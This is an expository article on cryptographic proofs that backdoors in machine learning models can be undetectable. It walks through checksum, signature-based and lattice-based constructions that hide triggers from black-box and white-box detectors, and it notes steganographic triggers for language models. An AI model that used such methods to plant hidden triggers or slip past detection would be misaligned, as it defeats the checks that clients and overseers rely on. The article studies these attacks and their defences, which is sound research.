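# Undetectable backdoors in machine learning models: which assumptions the impossibility theorems need

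## What does it mean to prove that a backdoor cannot be detected?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that lets whoever planted it alter the model's output on inputs of their choosing. A trigger is an input, or a change to an input, that activates the backdoor. For years, research on backdoors was mostly experimental, with new ways of planting them prompting new ways of finding them, and vice versa. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used methods from cryptography to prove that, for some kinds of model, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

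In their example, a bank pays an outside company, Snoogle, to train a classifier that decides loan applications from the customer's name, age, income, address and the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on labelled applications it held back and finds it as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval, and it sells customers instructions for making the change. The bank's test will not reveal this, because applications with exactly the right last digits almost never appear among those it held back. The bank could also try odd inputs or examine the weights one at a time. The definition below makes precise the question of whether any amount of checking would help.

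### The definition

The definition starts from what the client ordered. Call the honest training algorithm Train. It receives labelled examples from some data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1 (approve or refuse). A backdoor then consists of two more algorithms:

- Backdoor is also a training algorithm. It receives the same kind of data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret, the backdoor key bk.
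- Activate receives an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′.

The new input has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The first condition keeps x′ close to x. The definition leaves the measure of distance open; it could be, for example, the number of changed entries or the Euclidean distance. Without this condition the definition would be trivial to meet, since Activate could replace a refused application with another customer's approved one. The second condition requires the output to flip for every x in some set S, which may be the set of all inputs. For a model that outputs a number between −1 and 1, Activate also takes a target value, and the output must land within a margin β of that target.

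All this describes clumsy backdoors as well as subtle ones. What makes a backdoor undetectable is one more requirement: a model from Backdoor must be computationally indistinguishable from a model from Train. Let A be any detector, that is, any algorithm that receives a model and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". Its distinguishing advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|.$$

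A detector that always outputs "backdoored" has advantage 0, as does one that guesses at random. A perfect detector has advantage 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time detector has negligible advantage, whatever the data distribution.

Both terms refer to a number n, the security parameter, which both training algorithms receive and which sets the scale of the problem. The model's inputs need to be longer than n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n; it may use random numbers. A quantity is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n. The standard is this strict because a detector with advantage 1/n could examine about n² models from the same trainer and combine the evidence until it was nearly sure. A negligible advantage stays negligible after any polynomial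 number of repetitions.

An undetectable backdoor must leave a model about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because measuring accuracy on fresh data is an efficient test. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare in D. The same reasoning applies to every other property that a client can test efficiently, including robustness to small changes in the input. If Train guaranteed robust classifiers, Backdoor would return a classifier that efficient tests could not distinguish from a robust one, even though every input would have a trigger close by. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to certifying the robustness of a finished model.

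The other consequence is that a backdoor is undetectable only relative to a particular Train. The detector never sees h and $\tilde h$ side by side. It sees one model and has to decide which of two random procedures produced it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* makes this dependence on Train explicit in its definition.

If Train used no random numbers and the client had the training data, the client could in theory rerun Train and compare the weights, though a client who outsources training because they lack computing power may not be able to. A backdoor that can't be detected by inspecting the weights must therefore be hidden in the randomness of training.

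The choice of Train can also make a result look stronger than it is. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses program obfuscation to plant backdoors in a broad class of networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the honest models in that construction must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them a contrived baseline. The cleanest baseline is a network whose honest weights come from a known random distribution. The detector then has what *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls a natural null hypothesis, and a proof that the detector still fails is more convincing.

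### What the detector may see

Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the defender's view of the model, whereas in most writing on attacks they describe how much the attacker knows. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates the two cases with two kinds of client. In the black-box case, a company with no machine learning staff hands over its data, lets the trainer choose the network, and tests the result by running it. In the white-box case, a company that knows which network it wants and lacks only the computing power can specify the architecture and training procedure, then study every weight.

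With black-box access, the detector can only submit inputs and see outputs. The requirement becomes

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}(1^n)=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}(1^n)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

where the superscript means that A may query the model without reading it, and the right-hand side is another way of writing "negligible". With white-box access, the detector receives the complete description of the model, every weight and connection included. Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, give it the training data too. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since anyone who has the weights can run the model on whatever inputs they like. The converse fails. The black-box construction of 2022 adds a checker for digital signatures to the model, and a reader of the weights may simply notice it.

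A detector with access to statistics alone sees even less. Fix a set Q of functions q, each of which turns the model's answer and the true label into a number. The backdoor passes if, for every q in Q,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_D[q(h(X),Y)]-\mathbb{E}_D[q(\tilde h(X),Y)]\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The bank's accuracy check is of this kind. The guarantee is far weaker because the tolerance ε is a fixed number here and need not be negligible. Goldwasser and colleagues include it for completeness and prove their theorems for the two more demanding kinds of access.

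### What a conditional theorem rules out

The 2022 theorems are conditional. Their proofs show that a backdoor detector could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In the main white-box construction, the problem is to tell whether random vectors come from an ordinary Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution or from one that looks the same except for a faint pattern along a secret direction.

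A detector with advantage 1/10 could be used to tell patterned vectors from ordinary ones with the same advantage. Given a batch of vectors from an unknown source, someone could run the client's own training procedure with those vectors as the random first-layer weights. The resulting model would be backdoored if the vectors were patterned and honest if they were ordinary, so running the detector on the model would help identify the source. Therefore, if telling the two kinds of vectors apart is hard, no such detector exists.

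The theorem establishes that some way of planting a backdoor defeats every efficient detector, but detectors can still find many other backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that an attacker who only corrupts the training data would not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical tools pick up the traces. The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows but does not give the amount of work needed to inspect a network of a given size.

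A problem is hard in the worst case if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, and hard on average if every efficient algorithm fails on typical instances from a stated random source. Factoring illustrates the difference. Half of all whole numbers are even, so 2 is a factor, but no known efficient method for ordinary computers can factor the product of two large random primes. Backdoors need average-case hardness, because the trainer picks the key at random and the detector has to fail on that key. The conjecture P ≠ NP is about the worst case, and whether it would be enough to support cryptography is a long-standing open question, according to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*.

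### The assumptions, from weak to strong

The weakest assumption in use is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output, except with negligible probability. *Average-Case Complexity* explains that encryption and digital signatures are impossible without one-way functions, so anyone who relies on either already assumes they exist. One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which can then be used to build a black-box undetectable backdoor for any model.

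A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few basis vectors. In high dimension, it seems very hard to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector even roughly. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two lattice problems has no polynomial-time quantum algorithm: deciding whether the shortest vector is short or much longer, and finding a full set of short independent vectors. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of finding a hidden linear rule in noisy data, and continuous LWE (CLWE) is its version for Gaussian data, which supplies the patterned vectors above. The link between these problems and lattices is unusually strong, because an algorithm for typical instances of either one would yield a quantum algorithm for every instance of the lattice problems. Post-quantum cryptography also relies on lattice problems being hard,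 and Bogdanov and colleagues argue that a break would have consequences across all of modern computing.

The planted clique problem is to tell whether someone has planted a clique in a random graph. The graph has n points, and each pair is joined with probability one half. Someone plants a clique by picking k of the points and joining every pair among them. Polynomial-time algorithms succeed once k reaches the order of √n. Below that, nobody has found one despite decades of effort, and several broad families of algorithm provably fail, as *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) reports. The second white-box construction of 2022 depends on the conjecture that no such algorithm exists, by way of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction with few nonzero entries along which random data vary more than expected.

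There are two reasons to consider planted clique a less secure basis for undetectability than lattices. First, *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2014) notes that an algorithm with quasi-polynomial running time, which grows only a little faster than any polynomial, finds cliques as small as 2 log n. Second, counting edges gives a detector a slight advantage. A planted clique adds about k²/4 edges, while the total fluctuates by about n/3 from graph to graph, so the advantage is of order k²/n, which is small but not negligible. The conjecture can therefore rule out a reliable detector but not one with a slight advantage, and the definition of undetectability strictly requires ruling out both.

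The planted clique assumption still counts as stronger than the existence of one-way functions. *On the Cryptanalysis via Approximation of Cryptographic Primitives* (Alston and Wo, 2017) studies a one-way function whose security depends on planted clique, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) derives public-key encryption from planted clique and a second assumption about noisy linear equations. Neither planted clique nor the hardness of the lattice problems is known to be the stronger assumption.

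Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is one of the stronger assumptions. It rewrites programs so that, for any two programs of the same size and identical behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed it from four assumptions, including LWE, all of which must hold even against attackers with considerably more than polynomial time. The known constructions are far too slow for practical use. iO also doesn't hide a backdoor on its own, because its guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, and a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one on its triggers.

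### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Undetectability, as defined above, concerns only the task of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, given the model and no particular input. Discussions of the theorems often conflate this task with finding a trigger, recognising a trigger, or removing the backdoor, but one of these tasks can be possible when another is not.

Detecting a backdoor does not require finding a trigger. An inspector who reads the weights of Snoogle's classifier might come across the signature checker and know for certain that something is wrong, but still be unable to produce a working trigger, because that would mean forging a signature. Conversely, an input whose label flips after a small change proves little, since honestly trained classifiers also have such inputs, called adversarial examples. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and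 colleagues, 2024) describes the 2022 results as concerning the extraction of triggers from the model. The formal definition sets a higher bar for the attacker, who must prevent the detector from even telling that the model has a backdoor.

Detection at runtime means deciding whether a given input is a trigger. The same inspector could do this easily by running the signature checker on each application as it arrives, despite being unable to make a trigger. Christiano and colleagues chose to study this task because flagging a model without a particular input to examine can be impossible. They also argue that runtime detection is sufficient where the attacker can modify the model only once. In their version, the trigger is a random input that the attacker does not choose.

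Removing a backdoor does not require detecting it. In Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, compared removal to hand sanitizer, which works whether or not the hands were dirty. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about this kind of removal. The theorems assume nothing about the suspect model, but they require the true labels to follow a simple enough rule, such as a nearly linear one.

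### The premises

Every impossibility result in this area fixes the following, and each could be otherwise:

- What the detector may see, which ranges from averages over the data, through answers to queries, to every weight.
- How much the detector can compute. Polynomial time is the usual limit, and a detector without it could search through all possible keys.
- What the attacker controls: the whole of training, only the random numbers, or only some of the data.
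- Which models the proof covers, and which honest training algorithm serves as the standard of comparison.
- How the trigger comes about. The attacker may be able to turn any input into one, or may have to make do with an input that chance has picked.
- Which problems are hard, and whether they are hard on average or only in the worst case.

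## Why can't someone who only queries the model find the backdoor?

A detector with black-box access may submit inputs that no customer would send, but it can't find the backdoor unless one of them is a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any model so that such a detector fails. They first build a backdoor on a checksum as a warm-up, then replace the checksum with a digital signature.

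### The checksum backdoor

Take any trained classifier h whose input is a list of d numbers, and a security parameter n much smaller than d. The attacker divides the d coordinates into n groups $I_1, \dots, I_n$ of nearly equal size and draws a random string v of n bits, which is the backdoor key. For a given input, count the coordinates in each group that are zero or positive, and write 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. The input meets the checksum condition if the resulting n bits are exactly v:

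$$c(x)=1 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)=v_i \ \text{ for every } i=1,\dots,n,$$

where sgn is 1 for numbers that are zero or positive and 0 for negative ones, and ⊕ is addition in which 1 + 1 = 0.

The backdoored model $\tilde h$ computes h(x) and c(x) in parallel. It outputs h(x) unless the condition holds, in which case it outputs the sign of one coordinate, $x_{out}$. The result is still a neural network, because layers of simple threshold units can compute any circuit of logic gates.

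To make a trigger, the attacker gives $x_{out}$ the sign of the desired answer. In each group whose bit disagrees with v, the attacker then flips the sign of one other coordinate. This changes at most n + 1 coordinates and increases none in magnitude. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 coordinates. With n = 128, each group contains 1,176 of them, and the attacker changes at most 129 values, less than a tenth of one percent. If the values are centred on zero, the attacker can choose the ones nearest zero, where a sign change is least visible.

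### How much a query can reveal

For any input x fixed before the attacker draws v, each group's bit matches the corresponding bit of v with probability one half, independently of the others, so x meets the whole condition with probability $2^{-n}$ (Lemma 5.1 of the 2022 paper). The probability is over the choice of v, so it is the same however strange x is and wherever it came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the lemma to show that the backdoored network agrees with the original on almost every input. The lemma also implies, though the paper does not state this as a theorem, that a detector making $q$ queries finds the backdoor with probability at most $q \cdot 2^{-n}$, however much it computes.

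To see why, let a detector A make q queries, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers, and run it first on the honest model h. Its random choices and the answers of h together determine its queries $x_1, \dots, x_q$. None of them depends on v, since v plays no part in h. Now run A again with the same random choices on $\tilde h$. The answers match those of the first run, and so do the queries, until one of $x_1, \dots, x_q$ meets the checksum condition. If none does, A sees exactly the same answers both times and reaches the same verdict. Therefore

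$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}=1]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]\right| \le \Pr[c(x_i)=1 \text{ for some } i] \le q\cdot 2^{-n}.$$

With n = 128 and $2^{40}$ queries, about a trillion, the bound is $2^{-88}$, or roughly 3 in $10^{27}$.

The argument doesn't limit how long A computes between queries. A may be given the method, the groups, and even its own copy of h. It lacks only v, and each query tests one of $2^n$ candidates. A detector that could make $2^n$ queries would try them all and succeed, so the attacker's protection depends on the limit on queries. Every polynomial-time detector stays within that limit because it can make only polynomially many queries.

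Hiding a backdoor from black-box detectors requires no hardness assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues correctly write that undetectable backdoors can be planted in the black-box setting if one-way functions exist, but an attacker who only wants to hide the backdoor doesn't need that assumption.

The same reasoning applies to rare triggers more generally. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers triggers that a random hash function scatters over the input space, so that each input is a trigger with probability ε. An evaluator who makes m queries finds a trigger with probability at most mε, even if each query depends on the earlier answers. On average, such triggers are as rare in ordinary use as in testing. They become common in use only if someone with privileged information adds them to the inputs, as Snoogle's customers would.

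### Replacing the checksum with a signature

The checksum stays secret only while nobody reads the weights or sees a trigger. The string v is part of the network, so anyone who reads the weights can copy it and make triggers. Someone who knows the groups can also compute the n bits of v from a single trigger. Without knowing the groups, they would need more triggers, but the condition is only a set of n linear equations, and a large enough collection of triggers reveals them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* describes an even simpler design with the same two faults, in which the model checks for a fixed password in the lowest-order bits of the input. This would hurt Snoogle's business because the first customer could resell the password to everyone else.

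A digital signature scheme removes the second fault and part of the first. It has three algorithms. One generates a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk, another uses sk to compute a signature σ for a message, and the third, Verify, uses only vk to accept or reject a message with its claimed signature. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no polynomial-time adversary who has vk and can obtain signatures on messages of its choice can produce a new message-signature pair that Verify accepts, except with negligible probability. A different signature on an already signed message also counts as a new pair. Such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

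Theorem 5.4 of Goldwasser and colleagues uses this to plant a backdoor in the output of any training procedure. Suppose the input is a string of d bits and signatures are n bits long, with d greater than n + 1. Read the input as three parts: the last n bits are a possible signature σ, the bit before them is y, and the rest is w. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(vk,(w,y),\sigma)\text{ accepts}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

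The holder of the backdoor key sk activates the backdoor on an input by setting y to select the desired answer, signing the message (w, y) with sk, and writing the signature over the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, so the new input lies within Euclidean distance $\sqrt{n+1}$ of the old one.

The proof is a reduction showing that a detector that only queries the model could be used to forge signatures. Suppose such a detector could distinguish the backdoored model $\tilde h$ from the honestly trained model h with advantage a. A forger who has only the verification key vk could train h honestly, attach Verify to build $\tilde h$, and let the detector query it, running Verify on each query. The two models answer differently only on inputs that carry a valid signature, so the detector must submit such an input with probability at least a, and the forger can then copy the forged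 signature from it. If forging is infeasible, a must be negligible.

The forger can build $\tilde h$ without the signing key, so it could also give the detector the complete model, weights included, and ask for an input on which $\tilde h$ and h differ. An efficient algorithm that found such an input would again be forging signatures, so even someone who reads every weight cannot efficiently find a trigger. A checksum backdoor lacks this protection, because the same string v that is used to recognise a trigger is enough to make one.

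### What other people's triggers teach

The signature covers w and y, so it is valid only for one application and one answer. A customer who buys an alteration from Snoogle can submit that application again, but the signature won't work on a neighbour's form, or on the customer's own form if the stated income changes.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability, and they define it by comparing two observers. One receives the backdoored model and may also ask the holder of the key for backdoored versions of as many inputs as it likes, up to a polynomial number. The other receives the model alone. Each tries to output a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient observer of the first kind, some efficient observer of the second kind does as well, up to a negligible difference:

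$$\Pr[\text{success with triggers}]-\Pr[\text{success without triggers}]\le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The definition is comparative because ordinary models also have adversarial examples. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues argue that these are common because, if inputs are uniformly random bit strings of length d and a classifier errs on a constant fraction of them, even 1%, then almost every input is within about $\sqrt d$ bit flips of one that it gets wrong. This argument doesn't show how to find such inputs, but if an observer can find them without help, that ability can't be attributed to a backdoor. The lecture notes define non-replicability in absolute terms, as the difficulty of finding any nearby input with a different output. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an absolute requirement may be impossible to satisfy. Planted triggers are stronger than natural ones because they exist for every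 input and need only about $d^{\epsilon}$ changes, for a small constant ε, compared with about $\sqrt d$ in the general argument.

The proof of this property starts with an observer that succeeds with the help of triggers. The new trigger it outputs cannot carry a valid signature, because that would be a forgery. An observer without help can therefore imitate it. The unaided observer generates its own pair of keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the model with its own, and runs the first observer on the altered model, using its own signing key to answer every request for a trigger. The resulting pair of inputs does not rely on a signature, so it works on Snoogle's model too.

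The formal definition has a small gap because it forbids the observer to reuse a received trigger as the second member of its pair, but not as the first. An observer could therefore succeed without learning anything, by outputting a received trigger as the first member and the unaltered application as the second. Forbidding received triggers in both places closes the gap, and the proof then works as above.

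### Knowing that there is a backdoor

Theorem 5.4 does not extend to white-box detectors, which have access to the verification circuit in the weights. Ordinary training does not produce such circuits, so a detector that searched the network for a part that runs Verify with a fixed key would have an advantage close to 1.

The bank could show a court the public key and still be unable to produce a single application that the backdoor would approve. Searching for triggers is therefore a poor test for backdoors, and the bank would do better to read the model's weights, because the search can fail even when the backdoor is plainly visible in them.

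How easily someone inspecting the network could spot the checker depends on the implementation. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide it in Theorem 5.4. They show that checkers for certain lattice-based signatures fit in four layers, so adding one to a deeper network does not increase its depth. They expect the result to look more like a naturally trained network than an arbitrary checker would, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. Hiding the checker with program obfuscation is possible in principle, but it requires stronger assumptions and a different honest baseline.

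Finding a checker also doesn't prove bad intent, because checkers have legitimate uses. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) uses nearly the same circuit as a watermark that lets owners prove a stolen model is theirs, and as a way to restrict a model to authorised users. If the client ordered a training procedure that included such a checker, finding one would no longer distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one, and the client would have to ask who holds the key.

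### Room in the input

Both constructions assume that the input has spare coordinates that the attacker can alter without anyone noticing and without destroying information the classifier needs. This assumption is easy to miss because it appears in the theorem only as the condition d > n + 1. Whether the input really has such coordinates depends on the application.

An attacker needs to control enough bits of the input that a client can't try every combination. If the attacker can alter only k bits of an application, there are at most $2^k$ versions, and one of them must flip the answer. A client who knows which bits are free can try them all. If Snoogle's trigger were confined to the last four digits of the amount requested, the bank could submit one refused application in all 10,000 versions and watch for an approval. A checksum with n = 128 needs 129 free bits, equivalent to 39 decimal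 digits, and a 512-bit signature needs about 155 digits. No loan amount is that long, so a real attacker would need a longer input than the one in the bank example, such as a scanned document.

Ngo and colleagues hid a message and its signature in the lowest-order bits of an image's pixel values, where the change is invisible to the eye. A signature from the common scheme Ed25519 takes up 512 bits and fits easily into the small images of the CIFAR-10 collection, which have 3,072 values each. A signature from Dilithium2, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, takes up 2,420 bytes, or more than 19,000 bits. It is too large for CIFAR-10 images but fits into the larger ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier scored 92.26% without the backdoor and 92.29% with it, as long as the images carried no valid signature in the right place. With valid signatures, the backdoored classifier's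 score fell to 0.8%.

The black-box definition lets the detector see only the model's outputs, but a real client can also time the answers. In the experiment, extracting the hidden message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as the classification itself, with the longest delay relative to classification coming from Dilithium2 on a small network. On larger networks the delay was a smaller share of the total time, and Ngo and colleagues expect better engineering to reduce it.

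Hiding a signature in text is harder than hiding one in numbers, because changing one bit of a word's code produces a different word. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* therefore assumes a steganographic function, a way to encode a secret string in a prompt and read it back. It illustrates this with deliberate typing errors, where a misspelt word stands for 1 and a correctly spelt one for 0. At that rate, a 512-bit signature would need a prompt with at least 512 words that can be misspelt, and about half of them would be misspelt. The paper's construction for language models uses a single secret string instead of a signature, so anyone who sees one trigger can reuse the string. The paper leaves non-replicable backdoors in language models as an open problem, since a prompt has no obvious equivalent of a number's least significant digits.

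## How can a backdoor stay hidden from someone who reads every weight?

Anyone who reads the weights can spot a signature checker, so a backdoor can stay hidden from them only if it adds no new part to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues build such a backdoor for one kind of network. Their malicious trainer uses the architecture, data and training procedure that the client asked for, and changes only the source of the random numbers.

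### Random Fourier features

The training procedure is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer of m units. For each unit, the trainer draws a weight vector $g_i$ from the standard Gaussian distribution, meaning d independent bell-curve numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and a phase $b_i$ that is uniform between 0 and 1. On an input x, the unit computes the feature

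$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The vectors $g_i$ and the phases stay fixed from then on. Training only chooses the output weights $w_i$ in

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big),$$

where sgn now stands for +1 or −1. This last step is an ordinary linear classification problem, and the client may prescribe any method for solving it.

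Random features work because their products, on average, give a measure of similarity between inputs called the Gaussian kernel. The average of $\phi_i(x)\phi_i(y)$ over the random draw is $\tfrac12 e^{-2\pi^2\|x-y\|^2}$, so inputs that are close together have similar features and inputs more than about one unit apart have almost unrelated ones. With a width m of order $d\log(d/\varepsilon\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, the network reproduces this kernel to within ε everywhere, except with probability δ.

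### A shift that flips every feature

The malicious trainer picks a secret vector s, the backdoor key. The trainer draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks Gaussian but makes $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ fall very close to a half-integer, such as −2.5, 0.5 or 7.5. The trainer activates the backdoor on an input x by adding s to x.

To see the effect on one unit, write $\langle g_i,s\rangle=j_i+\tfrac12+\delta_i$, where $j_i$ is a whole number and $\delta_i$ a tiny error. Then

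$$\begin{aligned}\phi_i(x+s)&=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i+\delta_i)+2\pi j_i+\pi\big)\\&=-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i+\delta_i)\big)\approx-\phi_i(x).\end{aligned}$$

The term $2\pi j_i$ is a whole number of full turns, so it doesn't change the cosine. The term π is a half turn, which reverses the cosine's sign, so a unit that gave 0.8 now gives about −0.8. Since this happens in every unit, the weighted sum changes sign whatever the output weights are.

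The trainer can therefore use any honest method to train the output weights, including one that certifies its linear classifiers as robust to small changes in the features. The certificate doesn't protect against the backdoor, because the shift flips the sign of every feature.

The tiny errors matter only near the decision boundary. Each one changes its cosine by at most $2\pi|\delta_i|$. If the output weights form a vector of length 1, the new sum differs from the exact negative of the old one by at most $2\pi\sqrt m\,\max_i|\delta_i|$, so the sign is sure to flip if the old sum was larger than that in absolute value. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that training always leaves a margin of at least some fixed inverse power of $m$ on every valid input, and the trainer keeps the errors below an even smaller inverse power of $m$. If the margin exists only on some inputs, the backdoor is guaranteed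 to work only on those. The trainer could handle the rest with a standard search for adversarial examples, which is easy so close to the boundary.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a variant in which the inner products are close to whole numbers. Adding the key s to an input then leaves every feature unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answer on both inputs, even though they may be far apart. A key whose inner products are close to half-integers also works if it is added twice, because doubling them gives values close to whole numbers.

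### What the theorem claims

In Theorem 6.3 of the 2022 paper, the trainer can choose any whole number c, and the key has at most $k=d^{1/c}$ nonzero entries and a length of $2\sqrt k$. If at least one of the two lattice problems described earlier is hard for quantum computers, the backdoor is white-box undetectable for any data distribution, even if the detector also has the training data. It stays undetectable if the trainer reveals all the random numbers used in training, because those numbers are the vectors $g_i$ and the phases, which the detector can already see in the model.

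For an image with 150,528 values, the key changes 388 of them when c = 2 and 53 when c = 3.

The change to the input is larger than the number of altered coordinates suggests. A key of length $2\sqrt k$ spread over k entries changes each by about 2, in units where the weights have variance 1. In the same units, the honest network treats even two inputs at distance 1 as unrelated, because their similarity is only about $3\cdot10^{-9}$. With c = 2, the key in the image example is 39 units long. Rescaling the weights doesn't help the attacker, because the key has to scale with the distance at which inputs look alike. A client who checked that every value in an input lay within its usual range might well notice the shift, even though it meets the formal definition of closeness.

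### From a detector to lattice problems

A detector for the backdoored network would also detect the unusual weight vectors, so the proof has to show that these vectors are hard to tell from Gaussian ones.

*Continuous Learning with Errors* (2021) calls its distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The vectors lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along one hidden direction and follow an ordinary Gaussian in all the others. If the key has length L, the layers are 1/L apart, so with L = 39, about 39 layers fit into one standard deviation.

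The proof reaches lattice problems in three steps, the first of which reduces the problem from d dimensions to k. To make a weight vector, the trainer draws a pancake vector in k dimensions, puts its entries in k secret positions, and fills the rest with independent Gaussian numbers. Someone with k-dimensional vectors of unknown origin can pad them the same way and run a detector for d-dimensional vectors on the result, so the detector would work in k dimensions too.

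Security depends on k, the number of entries that the key changes, and not on the input size d. The theorem allows any c because k still grows as a power of d, but for an input of fixed size, a larger c makes the trigger sparser and easier to find, and can leave too little security. In the image example, c = 3 leaves a lattice problem in about 53 dimensions, which known algorithms can solve.

The next step connects pancakes to continuous learning with errors (CLWE). A CLWE sample is a pair (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector and

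$$z=\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

so z is the fractional part of the inner product plus a little Gaussian noise e. The problem is to tell such pairs from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. Given pairs of unknown kind, keep only the vectors y whose z is close to ½. If z has nothing to do with y, the surviving vectors are still Gaussian. If z follows the rule, the survivors have inner products close to half-integers, so they are pancake vectors. A pancake detector would therefore solve CLWE.

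The last step is the main theorem of Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*. Suppose that L is at least $2\sqrt k$ and that the ratio of L to the width of the noise is at most polynomial in k. Then any efficient algorithm for CLWE gives an efficient quantum algorithm that solves lattice problems approximately, to within polynomial factors, on every lattice. (They use a Gaussian with a smaller variance, so their condition on L is a little weaker in the units used here.)

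The core of their argument takes a lattice and its dual, which consists of all vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Suppose someone gives you a point t close to the dual lattice and asks for the nearest dual vector u. Write t = u + w, where w is the unknown offset, and draw a random vector y from the lattice. Then

$$\langle y,t\rangle=\langle y,u\rangle+\langle y,w\rangle=\langle y,w\rangle \pmod 1,$$

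because $\langle y,u\rangle$ is a whole number. The pair $(y,\langle y,t\rangle \bmod 1)$ is almost a CLWE sample with w as its secret. The only flaw is that y comes from a grid, and adding some Gaussian noise covers this up. A CLWE solver then recovers w, and t − w is the answer. A quantum procedure uses this ability to find nearest dual vectors to produce random lattice vectors that are shorter than the ones it started with, and repeating the procedure makes them short enough to solve the original problem. Each round loses a factor of about $\sqrt k$, and the condition on L is there to make up for the loss.

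In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) reduce ordinary learning with errors (LWE) directly to CLWE, without a quantum step. Their result also bases the hardness of CLWE on lattice problems being hard for classical computers, although the lattices then have only about $\sqrt k$ dimensions. They also prove hardness for sparse secrets, the kind of key the backdoor uses, and name backdoors among the applications.

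### Why averages and spectra miss the pattern

Spectral tests look for a direction in which a collection of vectors has unusual variance. Existing spectral defences apply these tests to a network's internal representations of the training examples to find the ones an attacker has poisoned. Here the training data are clean, so the test would have to find the hidden direction in the weights.

It fails because fine layers barely change the variance. Along the hidden direction, the variance exceeds 1 by about

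$$8\pi^2L^2\,e^{-2\pi^2L^2}.$$

With L = ½, the layers lie at ±1, ±3, ..., and the variance along the secret direction is 14% too high, which a few hundred vectors would reveal. With L = 1, the excess is about 2 parts in 10 million, and even someone who already knew the direction would need tens of trillions of vectors to measure it. The theorem requires L to be at least $2\sqrt k$. Even for a key with ten entries (k = 10), which is much too short to be secure against other methods, the excess would be about $10^{-339}$.

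Bruna and colleagues use this formula to attack CLWE through the covariance, in time about $e^{L^2}$ in their units. The attack becomes practical when L is as small as the square root of log k, so a trainer can't shorten the key that far. Gupte and colleagues show that CLWE is hard for L slightly above this level if LWE resists algorithms with near-exponential running time. The simplest spectral test is therefore close to the limit of what an efficient detector can do.

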